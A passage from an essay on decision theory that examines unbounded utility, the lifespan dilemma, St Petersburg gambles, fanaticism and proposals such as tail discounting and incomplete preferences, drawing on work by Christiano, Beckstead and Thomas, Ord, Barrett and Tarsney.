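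To keep only the finite version of the principle, a defender of unbounded utility needs a reason specific to infinite cases. One could exclude gambles that are better than every one of their possible results. A gamble with finitely many results can never be better than the best of them, so this limit wouldn't affect ordinary decision theory. But it exempts exactly the gambles in dispute, and it doesn't make Lin's journey look more sensible.

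### Omega's random ticket

A similar contradiction arises from preferences like those in the lifespan dilemma. *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, a 2022 LessWrong post by the researcher Paul Christiano, proves it without assuming a utility function, completeness or transitivity. The proof uses three conditions:

- *Antisymmetry.* A person never prefers A to B and also B to A.
- *Unbounded utilities.* There is an endless series of outcomes, each more than twice as good as the last. This means that an even chance of the next outcome, with some fixed baseline otherwise, is better than the last outcome for sure.
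- *Dominance.* If you replace every part of a mixture with something better, the mixture gets better, even if it has infinitely many parts.

Christiano notes that the proof also works if each outcome is only very slightly better than the last, so Omega's usual terms are enough. Suppose a person would always give up a millionth of their chance of survival to add one more ten to the tower. Omega gives them a ticket that assigns a random lifespan. The ticket carries a one-in-a-million chance of death within the hour, and each longer life is 0.999999 times as likely as the outcome before it.

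Whatever lifespan the ticket showed, the person would want to exchange it for a 0.999999 chance of the next lifespan and death otherwise. Even if it showed death, they would want to exchange it for a 0.999999 chance of 10^^3 years. So, by dominance, a ticket with the exchange built in is better than the original.

| Result | Chance with the original ticket | Chance with the exchange built in |
|---|---|---|
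| Death within the hour | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| 10^^3 years | 0.000001 × 0.999999 | 0.999999 × (0.000001) |
| 10^^4 years | 0.000001 × 0.999999² | 0.999999 × (0.000001 × 0.999999) |
| 10^^5 years | 0.000001 × 0.999999³ | 0.999999 × (0.000001 × 0.999999²) |

The two columns are equal in every row. The exchange has a one-in-a-million chance of killing the person, whatever the ticket shows, and this exactly replaces the original chance of death. The person therefore prefers the ticket to itself. An agent with a utility ceiling avoids the contradiction because it would decline the exchange if the ticket showed a long enough life.

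Many people who reject a ceiling on good outcomes also think there is no limit to how bad things can get. In that case, the post derives a contradiction from a weaker principle: if every part of a mixture is better than some outcome, then so is the mixture. Suppose a gamble has a 1/2 chance of gaining 1 unit of utility, a 1/4 chance of losing 3, a 1/8 chance of gaining 9, a 1/16 chance of losing 27, and so on. If we pair the first result with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, each pair is a loss on average, so the gamble is worse than nothing. But if we set the first result aside and pair the second with the third, the fourth with the fifth, and so on, the first result is a gain and each pair is a gain on average, so the gamble is also better than nothing.

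Several commenters on *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* rejected the assumption that a person must have preferences about every infinite lottery. Someone with unbounded utility could consider only lotteries with finite expected utility, those in which extreme outcomes are unlikely enough. The set of these lotteries contains every finite mixture of its members, which is all the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem needs from a set of lotteries.

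Christiano doubts that people can confine themselves to such lotteries. A child may grow up to face any of infinitely many decisions, so the child's parents already seem to face a lottery with infinitely many outcomes. Christiano suggests that someone committed to unbounded utility might have to stop using probabilities to describe uncertainty. This is drastic, and in a later addition to the post Christiano is more sympathetic to giving up dominance.

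### Which axioms force a bound

The oldest argument of this kind applies the von Neumann–Morgenstern continuity condition to three prospects. The best is a St Petersburg gamble, the middle one is a good life for certain, and the worst is immediate death. Even a tiny chance of playing the gamble has infinite expected utility, so every mixture of the gamble and death is better than the good life. But continuity requires some mixture to be exactly as good as the good life. Utility must therefore be bounded if continuity applies to prospects with infinitely many outcomes and the agent ranks them by expected utility. Beckstead and Thomas find this argument in Kenneth Arrow's 1965 work.

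A defender can give up continuity fairly easily. Russell and Isaacs regard it as a mathematical convenience and see no reason why a rational person could not value one thing infinitely more than another. Their argument therefore uses a different axiom, countable independence, which restates the countable sure-thing principle for mixtures of prospects. Under this axiom, replacing every part of a mixture with something at least as good never makes the mixture worse, and makes it better if at least one part improves.

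From this they derive a condition called limitedness, which rules out any infinite series of prospects in which each is at least twice as good as the last relative to some fixed baseline. Limitedness is weaker than having a bounded utility function. Their example is Maggie, who can go to the aquarium, go to the park or stay at home. She always prefers a higher chance of the aquarium, and considers the chance of the park only to break ties. No ordinary utility function fits her preferences, since the aquarium is infinitely better than the park. But her preferences satisfy limitedness, because a chance of the aquarium can double only until it reaches certainty.

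Countable independence thus permits a few outcomes of infinite value but excludes an endless series of ever better ones. Someone could consistently value an eternal life infinitely more than any finite life. For finite lives, though, the condition is as restrictive as a utility ceiling. If every one of Omega's trades were worth taking, the value of the lifespans would double about every 693,000 trades, without end.

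### Any chance of an infinite payoff

Fanaticism about finite goods has consequences for infinite ones. Suppose a fanatic can have either x happy years for certain or a chance p of living happily for ever. For the fanatic, some finite number of happy years, y, is large enough that a chance p of y years is better than x years for certain. A chance p of living happily for ever is at least as good as the same chance of y years. By transitivity, it is better than x years for certain, however large x is and however small p is. Beckstead and Thomas call this infinity obsession. Besides fanaticism, the derivation needs only transitivity, outcome-outcome dominance and the assumption that an infinite payoff is better than a finite one.

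A fanatic demands a larger finite prize as the odds get worse, but would accept any nonzero chance of an infinite prize. Wilkinson's example is a donor with $2,000. One charity will use the money to prevent a death from malaria. The other studies how to run minds on positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future, and has some minute chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible. A fanatic must fund the research even if the chance is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ and the malaria charity would save a billion people. An agent with bounded utility might instead give n lives a utility of n/(n + 1,000,000) and infinitely many lives a utility of 1. It would save a million people for certain unless the chance of infinitely many lives was above one half.

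If the fanatic also accepts the sure-thing principle for two cases, a higher chance of an infinite payoff always beats a lower one, whatever finite goods are at stake. Almost any action might slightly change that chance, and current cosmology doesn't rule out infinite payoffs. A fanatic could assign infinite payoffs a probability of zero, but would then have to treat some serious physical theories as certainly false.

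This may matter little in practice. Beckstead and Thomas consider the suggestion that a flourishing civilization is the best means to both infinite payoffs and enormous finite ones, so the fanatic should act much like everyone else. But the fanatic's reasons would be strange. The main reason to avoid smoking would be the hope of surviving until someone discovers how to provide infinite value, and the pain of lung cancer would be a minor consideration. The fanatic might also begin to act differently from everyone else. Our descendants might be almost certain that infinite payoffs are impossible, and have to divide their resources between building a utopia and looking for such a payoff. If they were obsessed with infinity, they would probably spend nearly everything on the search, and continue unless they became completely certain that it would fail.

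### Expected utilities that do not exist

Lin could avoid her troubles by staying away from St Petersburg tickets, but some agents cannot avoid the problem. In 2007 Peter de Blanc proved that if an agent has an unbounded, computable utility function and gives some probability to every hypothesis about its surroundings that a computer program could express, then every action open to it has an undefined expected utility.

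The proof relies on payoffs growing faster than probabilities shrink. A short program can specify an enormous number, and as programs get longer, the largest payoff they can describe grows like the Busy Beaver function, faster than any computable function. If the probabilities of the hypotheses shrink only at a computable rate, they shrink too slowly to offset this growth, and the sum that should give the expected utility does not converge.

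De Blanc's theorem covers only agents whose utility depends on what they perceive. A utilitarian cares whether distant people are really happy, so the theorem doesn't show that a utilitarian's expected utilities are undefined. Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson argued more generally in 2012 that an action has infinite expected utility if the agent assigns any positive probability, however small, to its starting a St Petersburg game with large enough prizes.

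A defender could assign probabilities that shrink as fast as the stakes grow. In the comments on Christiano's post, one participant considers a "leverage penalty", which makes it very unlikely that any one person's decision affects a vast number of people. One reply is that if 3^^^3 people can exist at all, they might all be making ordinary decisions of their own. Then no individual has unusual influence, but the total at stake is just as large. For someone who cares about the value of the whole world, the penalty would also have to make large worlds improbable, and it is hard to justify that except by the wish to keep expected utility finite.

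### Theories without a ceiling

None of this proves that unbounded utility is incoherent. *Utility need not be bounded*, a LessWrong post, revises Savage's axioms to permit unbounded utility while covering every case the original axioms allow. Gambles such as the St Petersburg game become "second-class citizens", much as functions with infinite integrals are in mathematics.

Zachary Goodsell has developed a theory of this kind for ethics. *Decision theory unbound* (2024) re-examines the basic principles connecting probability and value in light of the puzzles, and aims to show that unbounded utility is compatible with a desirable decision theory. Goodsell's *Symmetries of Value* (2025) studies principles that can rank some gambles even when their expected utility is undefined. One is that reversing the sign of every payoff should reverse the ranking. Suppose a fair coin decides whether you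 win or lose the result of a St Petersburg gamble. Reversing the signs leaves the probability of each payoff unchanged, so the gamble can be neither better nor worse than nothing, since either would imply the other.

Any such theory must still give something up. Christiano proved that if it ranks every infinite lottery and accepts Omega's trades at every lifespan, it must reject dominance for infinite mixtures. Russell showed that if it keeps stochastic dominance and counts only the number of good lives, it must let distant lives affect some choices.

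In *Evaluating the Infinite*, Toby Ord proposes giving infinite expectations different sizes. He uses the hyperreal numbers, which extend the real numbers to include infinitely large and infinitely small ones. Each hyperreal can be written as an endless sequence of real numbers, and the sequence 1, 2, 3, ... represents an infinite number called ω. Ord takes the value of an infinite sum to be the sequence of its running totals. For the St Petersburg gamble, adding the contributions to expected utility from payoffs of 1, 2, 3 and so on gives running totals of 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, .... The nth total is the logarithm of n to base 2, rounded down, so the gamble's expected utility is the logarithm of ω, rounded down. This is infinite but far smaller than ω, and a half chance of playing the gamble is worth exactly half as much.

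Ord argues that it is premature to adopt a utility ceiling to solve a technical problem about infinite options, since a ceiling also changes how people should choose between finite ones. The method shows that infinite expectations need not all be equal, but it is less successful with Lin's problem. If her ticket is worth some infinite amount, she should be willing to trade a guaranteed outcome of that value for it, even though she knows she will win a finite prize and regret the trade. Ord's best guess is that we should give up the principle that forbids such trades.

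The arithmetic also has gaps. Doubling every prize in the St Petersburg gamble raises its value to 2 units less than double, because the method adds up contributions in order of payoff. Ord suggests adding them in order of probability instead. The theory violates the usual form of continuity, and it remains fanatical, since any ordinary chance of a payoff of ω beats every finite good. Ord suspects that the remedy for fanaticism lies in limits on what morality can demand, so that taking a long shot might be better without being required.

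Wilkinson accepts fanaticism, concluding that "the cure is worse than the disease". But when Lin sets out to exchange her ticket, she is as inconsistent as the person in Wilkinson's Indology objection.

### Finite prospects

The lifespan dilemma arises without these infinite gambles, since each prospect in Omega's chain has only two possible outcomes. A person with unbounded utility could avoid the contradictions about St Petersburg gambles and random tickets by refusing to rank any gamble with infinitely many outcomes, but would still trade a good chance of an immense life for almost certain death. Maximizing unbounded expected utility satisfies all four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions and both dominance principles among prospects with finitely many outcomes, so the case against accepting the whole chain still depends on judging its end worse than its beginning.

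The problem raised by the infinite gambles doesn't depend on that judgement. Someone who distrusted it completely and accepted all 2.3 billion trades without regret would still have to decide which principle to give up if Omega then offered them a random ticket.

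## Ignoring small probabilities, or leaving preferences incomplete

A person whose utility has no ceiling could still refuse the gamble at the end of Omega's chain, on the grounds that a chance of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ is too small to act on. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli wrote in a letter of 1714 that very small probabilities "must be neglected and assumed to be zero". The philosophers Nicholas Smith (2014) and Bradley Monton (2019) have defended versions of this idea, which Monton named Nicolausian discounting.

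### What to ignore

The simplest version is to ignore every outcome with a probability below some threshold, such as 1 in 100,000. Beckstead and Thomas consider this fatally flawed, because an outcome's probability depends on how finely one describes it. Suppose the devil offers a 50% chance of ten happy years. Under that description, the outcome's probability is far above the threshold. But if we distinguish 100,000 equally likely and slightly different ways those years could go, each has a probability of 1 in 200,000, and an agent who ignores all of them sees no value in the offer.

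*Some thoughts on fanaticism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes grouping outcomes until each group's probability passes the threshold for being counted. Only outcomes of similar value can be grouped. Otherwise, a tiny chance of an enormous prize could pass the threshold by being grouped with a modest prize. According to the essay, this rule still fails for some prospects. With a threshold of one in a million, it ignores every outcome of a prospect that has two million equally likely outcomes, each worth a hundred times as much as the one before.

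Beckstead and Thomas repair the idea differently, with a rule they call tail discounting. The agent orders a prospect's outcomes from worst to best and sets aside the two tails. An outcome is in the upper tail if the chance of getting it or something better is below the threshold, and in the lower tail if the chance of getting it or something worse is. The agent ranks prospects by the expected value of what remains and uses the tails only to break ties. Dividing the ten happy years into many finely described versions no longer makes the agent ignore them, because the versions stay together in the ordering and their combined probability is still 50%.

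### Where a tail discounter stops

An agent with a threshold of 1 in 100,000 accepts 11,507 of the devil's trades, which leaves it with a chance of just over 1 in 100,000 of living 10^11,507 years. The next trade would take the chance just below the threshold, so the agent refuses it, whatever the payoff. *In Defence of Moderation* (Barrett 2024) lists some thresholds that other writers have proposed. The table shows how many of the 50,000 trades each one allows.

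| Threshold | Proposed by | Trades accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | Buffon (1777) | 9,205 |
| 1 in 144,768 | Condorcet (1785) | 11,876 |
| 1 in 2 quadrillion | Monton (2019) | 35,214 |

The agent with bounded utility x/(x + 100) accepts only five of these trades and stops with a 99.5% chance of 100,000 years. With better-designed offers, the devil could reduce its chance of survival to about 1%, but no lower. The difference is larger in the lifespan dilemma. A tail discounter with a threshold of 1 in 100,000 accepts about 11.3 million of Omega's trades. The bounded agent whose utility reaches half the ceiling at a height of ten stops after 3,154, with a 79.75% chance of survival. To stop that early, a discounter would have to treat a chance of more than 75% as negligible.

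Tail discounting therefore rules out the last part of the chain but permits most of what people dislike about it. Beckstead and Thomas point out that with this threshold, any guaranteed good is worse than a 0.000011 chance of some greater finite good. They see no way to set the threshold so that it excludes all the objectionable long shots and nothing else. Raising it would exclude more of them, but would also make the agent ignore risks that sensible people insure against.

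Near the threshold, the agent is also more timid than a bounded one. Under what Beckstead and Thomas call threshold timidity, a payoff with a probability below the threshold is never better than a positive payoff with a probability above it, however much larger the first payoff is and however close the probabilities are. For example, creating 10⁸⁰ good lives with a probability very slightly below 1 in 100,000 is no better than creating one good life with a probability very slightly above it. For an agent who assigns n lives a utility of n/(n + 1,000,000), the first option has about a million times the expected utility of the second. The rule is even harder to accept for suffering. A tail discounter would agree to make a year of torture a trillion times longer in order to lower its probability from just above the threshold to just below it.

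Monton suggests replacing the sharp threshold with a function that falls smoothly, so that probabilities slightly above the cut-off get almost no weight. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* endorses this, but concedes that any prospect above the cut-off still beats any below it. As with Buchak's risk function, the devil can make up for a small weight with a bigger payoff as long as the weight is above zero, so the smooth function can't guarantee that the agent stops before the cut-off.

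Small risks also add up. The essay gives the risk of death in a car as about two in a billion per mile. A person who ignored risks of that size and judged each mile separately would never wear a seatbelt, although the lifetime risk of dying in a crash is about 1 in 100. The essay proposes that the agent keep a running total and count the losses once their combined probability passes the threshold. In the lifespan dilemma, this happens at the thirteenth trade. The agent then weighs the whole loss against the gain, finds the gain much larger, and keeps trading.

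### A vague threshold

Condorcet's threshold of exactly 1 in 144,768 looks absurd, and any other exact figure would be hard to defend. Wilkinson complains that rejecting fanaticism can make judgements "absurdly sensitive" to tiny differences in probability. Francis adds that, in practice, decision makers would sometimes need arbitrarily precise probability estimates to know which option is better.

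Barrett answers that the boundary between negligible and non-negligible probabilities is vague. He defends what he calls moderation, the rejection of fanaticism, and accepts that a slight drop in probability is worth a large enough gain as long as both probabilities are non-negligible. Fanaticism follows only if one also assumes that a slight drop never turns a non-negligible probability into a negligible one. That assumption resembles the one behind the ancient paradox of the heap, that removing one grain of sand never turns a heap into something else. This seems true of each grain, yet removing enough grains, one at a time, leaves no heap.

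If the boundary is vague, we should expect every one of the devil's trades to look like an improvement, even though the last ticket is clearly worse than the first. Barrett thinks this explains people's reactions better than fanaticism does, since fanatics must dismiss the judgement about the last ticket. He also notes that other norms have no exact boundary. For example, nobody can say how many seconds a parent may look away from a child before inattention becomes negligence.

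This is a good answer to the complaint that any stopping point is arbitrary, but a bounded agent can give it too. A person may have no exact utility ceiling, only a range of ceilings that fit their values about equally well, and so no exact trade at which they should stop. Vagueness also doesn't make a discounter stop sooner. A 1% chance is clearly not negligible, so Barrett's principle and transitivity imply that a 1% chance of a long enough life is better than an 80% chance of 10^(10^10) years, and someone who finds that exchange unreasonable needs a different theory.

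### Probabilities that are already substantial

Barrett describes a donor who can give either to a charity that will certainly save 1,000 lives or to research with a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of producing 10²⁷ happy lives. A tail discounter ignores that chance and gives to the charity. Now suppose there is a separate 1% chance that the 10²⁷ lives will exist whatever the donor does. Funding the research raises the total chance to very slightly more than 1%. That outcome is now too probable to fall wholly in the upper tail, so the discounter counts the increase, which is worth a billion lives in expectation, and funds the research.

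So the choice depends on something the donor can't affect, as it does in the objections about ancient Egypt. Tarsney notes that when the risk of human extinction is about one half, a tail discounter will sacrifice as much as an ordinary expected value maximizer to reduce it by a tiny amount. In Barrett's example, the agent with utility n/(n + 1,000,000) still chooses the charity, because an extra thousand lives are worth about a thousandth of the ceiling in the 99% of cases where the vast population doesn't exist. The bounded agent accepts such a small chance of making a difference only when the good outcome is already very likely.

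Petra Kosonen and Pietro Cibinel have both pressed this objection and considered a version of discounting that avoids it. In this version, the agent first works out the difference each option would make, compared with what would happen anyway, and then ignores tiny probabilities of making an enormous difference. Barrett calls this difference-making discounting and is inclined to accept it. Under it, the donor supports the charity no matter how likely the 10²⁷ lives were to begin with.

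However, each trade the agent makes changes what would happen anyway. Barrett reports Cibinel's example of an agent who ignores chances of 5% or less and is certain to receive $1,000,000.

1. The agent can lower its chance of the million to 95% in return for a sure $50. It ignores the lost 5% and accepts.
2. It can then lower the chance to 90% for another $50. It again ignores the lost 5% and accepts.
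3. It can now give back the $100 and return to certainty. The difference of 10% is too large to ignore, so the agent pays a fee to return.

Omega can do the same to an agent that ignores chances below 1 in 100,000. The first trade lowers the agent's chance of survival by only eight in ten million, and each later trade lowers it by less, so the agent sees every trade as a pure gain. After about 11.3 million trades, its chance of survival is below the threshold. If Omega then offers the original 80% chance for a penny, the agent pays, because it ignores the tiny chance of a longer life that it would be giving up. This is the money pump from Yudkowsky's first round. Barrett acknowledges that making the threshold vague doesn't prevent such cycles.

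Difference-making discounting also violates stochastic dominance. Barrett illustrates this with an artificially high threshold, so that the agent ignores a 20% chance and would rather save one person for certain than take a 20% chance of saving 1,000. Suppose other people's efforts will save 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 people, with equal probability, and the gamble pays off in the case where they save nobody. The certain rescue gives equal chances of a total of 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, and the gamble gives equal chances of 1, 2, 3, 4 or 1,000. The gamble is plainly better, but an agent who looks only at differences still chooses the certain rescue.

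### News that reverses a choice

All these forms of discounting conflict with the independence condition of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, because a chance that is negligible now may not be negligible after good news. Kosonen calls the resulting money pump "a difficult challenge" for discounters. In Barrett's example with two boxes, there is a 10% chance that both are winners, and if they are, a fair coin decides what the risky box contains.

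| | Losers (90%) | Winners, tails (5%) | Winners, heads (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe box | $10 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Risky box | $20 | $0 | $1,000,000 |

An agent who ignores chances of 5% or less values the safe box at about $109 and the risky one at about $20, so it will pay to have the safe box. It then learns whether the boxes are winners. If they are, the risky box offers an even chance of a million dollars, which is too likely for the agent to ignore. If they aren't, the risky box contains $10 more than the safe one. Either way, the agent pays to switch to the risky box, which it could have had for free.

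Foresight doesn't help, because an agent who knows it would switch after hearing the news will pay to take the safe box immediately, even though it could get the same box for free by waiting. A bounded agent avoids this the same way it escapes the Indology objection, by averaging over everything it might learn.

Barrett accepts that discounters violate these principles, but replies that fanatics are no better off. Fanatics can't combine separability with stochastic dominance either. In a case like Lin's two tickets, a fanatic might also pay an arbitrarily large sum to swap the result of one St Petersburg gamble for another that hasn't been played. Discounters avoid this trap. With Monton's threshold, for example, the gamble is worth only about 50 units, less than many of its possible prizes. Barrett concludes that consistency gives no reason to prefer fanaticism.

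The reply works against fanatics, but a defender of bounded utility can raise the same objections without being open to them. Barrett grants that a bound can avoid the money pumps. He sets bounded utility aside because of its verdicts about likely goods. If saving 1,000 people would bring utility close enough to its ceiling, a bounded agent prefers that certain rescue to a 90% chance of creating 10²⁷ happy lives. A tail discounter takes the 90% chance, as most people would. Barrett says he has not carefully assessed the merits of bounded utility and that some may in the end think it the best theory. Someone choosing between the two has to weigh the discounter's more sensible verdicts at ordinary probabilities against its inconsistent responses to news, and Barrett's comparison with fanatics doesn't settle that.

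### Comparing prospects quantile by quantile

Tarsney describes a form of discounting that fully satisfies the intuition against fanaticism. It uses quantiles, which are positions in a prospect's outcomes, ordered from worst to best. The 0.5 quantile is the median outcome, and the 0.75 quantile is the outcome three quarters of the way along. In a typical long shot, the safe option is slightly better at almost every quantile, and the risky option is much better over a very narrow range. Under quantile discounting, the agent should prefer the safe option if that range is narrow enough and the range where the safe option is better is wide enough, regardless of the size of the differences.

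An agent who follows this rule will choose some sure improvement over a small enough change in probability, whatever the starting odds. Tarsney's theorem implies that such an agent has cyclic preferences.

The lifespan dilemma produces such a cycle if the rule compares the widths of the two ranges, an alternative Tarsney also mentions. Suppose the agent prefers whichever prospect is better over a range at least a thousand times as wide. In each of Omega's trades, the range where the longer life is better is about a million times as wide as the range where the old prospect is better, so the agent accepts every trade. After about 6.9 million trades, its chance of survival is below 0.08%. The original prospect is now better over a range a thousand times as wide, so the agent prefers it to the one it has. The rule thus reproduces the contradiction between two common intuitions about the dilemma,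 that each step is good and that the end is bad.

### Missing preferences

Tarsney's own response to the theorem is to let an agent have no preference between some prospects. In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney (2026) defends the broader view that rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks and rules out only the most comprehensive forms of fanaticism and of its opposite.

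A missing preference differs from indifference. Adding a penny to either option would lead an indifferent person to choose it, but someone who lacks a preference may remain undecided. On Tarsney's proposal, a person's choices gradually fill the gaps in their preferences. Someone who picks one prospect over another treats it as at least as good from then on, and accepts whatever follows by transitivity.

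In Tarsney's circle of sure improvements, four trades lead from prospect A, which guarantees one outcome, to prospect E, which guarantees a slightly worse one.

1. At the start, the person prefers A to E and has no other preferences among the five prospects.
2. They trade A for B. They now regard B as at least as good as A, and therefore as better than E.
3. They trade B for C, and then C for D. By the same reasoning, D is now at least as good as A and better than E.
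4. When someone offers E in exchange for D, they refuse.

The person has behaved like a thorough anti-fanatic for three trades and has avoided the sure loss. They now regard D as at least as good as A, so they won't pay to go back to A, and this money pump can't exploit them.

The same policy stops a person in the lifespan dilemma, but it may stop them very late. If they firmly prefer the original prospect only to the final one, they can accept every trade except the last and end up with a chance of survival barely above 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. To stop sooner, they must also firmly prefer the original to some of the prospects before the final one. If they prefer it to every prospect with less than a 50% chance of survival, they can accept about 470,000 trades but must refuse the one that would take them below 50%. By then they are committed to regarding a 50% chance as at least as good as the 80% they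 began with.

The proposal explains how the person can refuse without contradicting themselves, but it doesn't explain why a 50% chance should be the limit. Whether they must refuse also depends on their earlier trades, not just on the two prospects in front of them. Suppose a second person with the same initial preferences receives the 50% chance as a gift. They have not judged it to be at least as good as the original 80% chance, so they can accept the trade that the first person must refuse. Tarsney allows that an agent who uses all of this freedom may have unreasonably extreme attitudes to risk without being clearly irrational.

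A person with such gaps in their preferences still counts as timid. They also get little guidance when Omega makes its first offer, since accepting and refusing are both permissible. By contrast, a bounded agent's utility function gives it reason to accept that offer and to stop later.
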